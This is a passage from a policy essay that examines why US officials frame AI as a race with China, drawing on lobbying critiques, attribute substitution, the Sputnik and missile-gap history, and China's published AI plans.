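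Critics have seen the same argument in debates over other policies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found that companies and national security figures used it to resist antitrust and privacy rules and to seek state support. Its *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the race "a critical asset for US AI firms". Leach argues that speakers at the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024 made alternatives to the industry's preferred rules sound infeasible or even anti-American. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) describes how companies went within two years from promising to benefit all of humanity to warning about China. She thinks rivalry with China was about the only argument that could get both parties to support spending on AI. She shares the belief behind the warnings, that AI is too powerful to let rivals take the lead, but objects to the rhetoric because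 it could push China into a race.

All this shows that companies gain from the argument and repeat it, but not that officials believe it because of them. In 2017, Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that one official concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In May 2023, when Altman had the most attention from senators, he asked them to introduce licensing for AI.

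The dates don't fit a simple story of corporate persuasion either. Transformer's article dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its national AI plan, but Cruz was warning about China in 2016. The article's author is also not a neutral observer, because she has written a paper on the subject with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a leading critic of the race narrative. She discloses that Transformer's main funder also funded RAND and CSET, which she says helped shape the Biden administration's thinking. So both people who feared AGI and people who were selling something spread the idea of a race.

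Companies also disagree about how America should compete. Nvidia says America wins by selling its chips widely, while Anthropic wants tighter export controls. Committees choose their witnesses, and may invite an executive because that person already agrees with the chair.

### Is "who is ahead?" easier to answer than "how soon?"

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed in 2002 that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing, which they called *attribute substitution*. They expected it when what people are asked to judge is hard to assess, something related comes readily to mind, and they don't check their answer. In one of their examples, researchers asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the last month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but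 the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first, as if students were using their dating lives to judge their happiness.

Officials have little evidence about how soon AGI will arrive, but they can easily find and state a ranking of American and Chinese models. They may therefore answer the question about rank and feel that they have dealt with the one about timing. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, write that officials in Washington often ask them who is winning. In the 2025 hearings, members repeatedly heard a forecast and then asked about China.

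But asking about China instead of timelines isn't substitution in Kahneman and Frederick's sense. A member who changes the subject may just care more about China. To show substitution, researchers would need an experiment like the one on dating. They could ask officials, in random order, when they expect AGI and how far behind they think China is. If the two answers were much more closely related when the China question came first, that would be evidence of substitution. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

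The question about rank also isn't obviously easier. The rest of Iyengar's March 2023 headline was "It's Not That Simple", and witnesses in April 2025 gave answers ranging from "neck-and-neck" to less than a year behind. Krishnan said the country still needed a "metric for winning", according to Axios. These objections are weaker than they seem, because the theory requires only that an answer, even a bad one, come easily to mind.

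Other biases could have a similar effect. Abiri cites Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon, who argued that many common errors of judgement favour hawks. For example, people tend to see a rival's actions as hostile and to overrate their own side's chances in a conflict. If so, officials might find a race plausible even when they have good information about timing.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

American officials had faced a similar shock on 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Like R1, Sputnik was a rival's achievement, and it set off an argument about who was ahead. The intelligence agencies also revised a timeline after the launch. In March 1957, they had judged that the Soviet Union could have its first intercontinental missiles ready for use in 1960 or 1961. In December, they moved the estimate to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, partly because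 of Sputnik and partly because the Soviet Union had tested such a missile that August.

This supports the idea that officials didn't revise their AI timelines because they had none to revise. The agencies had written an estimate in 1957, someone was responsible for updating it, and talk of competition didn't prevent that.

The response to Sputnik also fits the idea that politicians use talk of a race to pass measures they already want. Bills to give schools federal money had failed in the House in 1956 and 1957. In 1958, Congress passed a large education aid programme and named it the National Defense Education Act.

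The "missile gap" shows how wrong a belief about standing can be. In the years after Sputnik, many politicians, including John F. Kennedy, said that the Soviet Union was ahead or soon would be in long-range missiles. The Air Force, which stood to receive more missiles, gave higher estimates of Soviet numbers than the Army and Navy did. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

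A mistake about who leads in AI could last longer than the one about the missile gap, because satellite photographs can't show who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are often inaccurate. But Sputnik and the missile gap both concerned a rival's weapons, so neither helps explain why an American AI model would lead to talk about China.

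### Does the framing make sense?

If relative position matters most when AI is advancing fast, it is sensible for people who believe AI is advancing fast to talk about competition. Some officials seem to have reasoned this way. According to Transformer, people around the Biden administration expected AGI to arrive soon and suddenly, and thought that whoever had it first would gain a lasting advantage. They concluded that the United States had to keep China from getting there first. In texts by people who reason this way, talk of competition could be a sign that they expect AGI soon. *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy*, from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford, similarly starts with "breakneck" progress and argues for staying ahead of China.

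The strongest version of the argument is that once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the leader's systems will improve faster than the follower's, so even a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up. Amadori and colleagues call this the "dominance doctrine". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

The formula for the capability gap shows how this could happen. If the frontier sped up tenfold and China stayed eight months behind, the gap would grow from 10 points on Epoch AI's index to 100, or five times the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. But if Chinese laboratories sped up at the same moment, the gap wouldn't grow. The argument therefore depends on whether the follower can quickly get whatever made the leader faster.

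Recent experience suggests that a lead in AI can often disappear within months. DeepSeek's R1 came about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and Abiri cites a measure on which the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He argues that such a short lead isn't worth giving up safety rules for. Someone who disagrees could reply that the past is a poor guide because no AI system has yet taken over AI research, and that a leader with such a system would guard it more closely.

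CNAS's *America Can Win the AI Race* (2023) makes a less dramatic case from history. In 1790, Europe, China and India had roughly equal shares of world manufacturing. By 1900, Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%. A country clearly can lose its position by falling behind in a major technology. But that change took 110 years and depended on how widely countries used machines, so it supports adopting AI broadly more than it supports being a few months ahead in building it. Stephan Lang, a former State Department official, gave another reason for wanting to lead when he told Roll Call that exporting American systems would spread American ideas about privacy and the role of government, in place of China's use of data to monitor its citizens.

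Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would help with safety, because the leader could use some of it for extra safety work. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed China would not attack before America reached superintelligence, that it would then accept American terms, and that the American government would want to use its lead for safety. They think a race would more likely take time away from safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it.

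Critics also question whether China is in the race. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the narrative in which China is racing to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He isn't denying that the two countries compete over chips, sales and military uses of AI.

The public record mostly supports him. Transformer reports that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI in industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI once, cautiously, as something to "explore". The Chinese government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards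 Different Ends in AI*, a Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo said that the idea of AGI wasn't driving Communist Party policy.

China's published plans may not show whether it wants to race to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build it, and a secret programme wouldn't appear in a published plan. China also has fewer advanced chips than the US, which makes it hard to tell whether it doesn't want to race or can't. Chinese companies' choices would be better evidence of their aims if they could buy all the chips they wanted.

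A race that American speakers largely invented could become real, so the two sides could both turn out to be right, at different times. Werner argues that warnings about losing to China encourage China to speed up, which then seems to confirm the warnings. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" between American controls and Chinese retaliation.

Some analysts agree that the US and China are competing in AI but reject the idea of a single race. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including races to innovate, to use AI in national security and to spread it through the economy.

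### Telling the explanations apart

Legal powers are the easiest explanation to test, because orders cite their legal authority at the top. They explain the threat findings in a few orders, but little else. The idea that officials were simply reading the evidence can be tested by comparing Chinese models with American ones. It explains the attention to DeepSeek's R1, but not the silence about OpenAI's o3. A committee's task clearly affects how much its members talk about China. But in April 2025, the House committees on science and on energy also discussed R1 mainly as news about China, so a committee doesn't need a special mandate on China to discuss it that way.

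Politicians' gains are much harder to separate from companies' gains, because both often want the same policies. September 2026 offers a partial test. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a slowdown, and Trump refused because of the contest with China. If he had only been repeating what the leading AI companies told him, he would have changed his argument when they changed theirs. But other companies still wanted speed. That August, Zuckerberg had written in favour of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

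The Biden and Trump administrations both presented AI as a race with China, although some of Biden's officials expected AGI soon and Krishnan, under Trump, rejected the idea. Under Biden, winning came to mean keeping China from reaching AGI first, while for Sacks it meant that the world "runs on the American technology stack". So a belief in fast progress can lead officials to frame AI as a competition, but they can also do so without it.

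Attribute substitution is the one explanation that can't be tested at all with these texts, because a transcript doesn't show which question a member was trying to answer. The explanation that officials lacked timelines should get a better test soon. The Pentagon's committee on advanced AI is due to report in January 2027. If its report gives a timeline and officials still respond to the next surprising American model by talking only about China, the lack of an earlier estimate can't be the reason.
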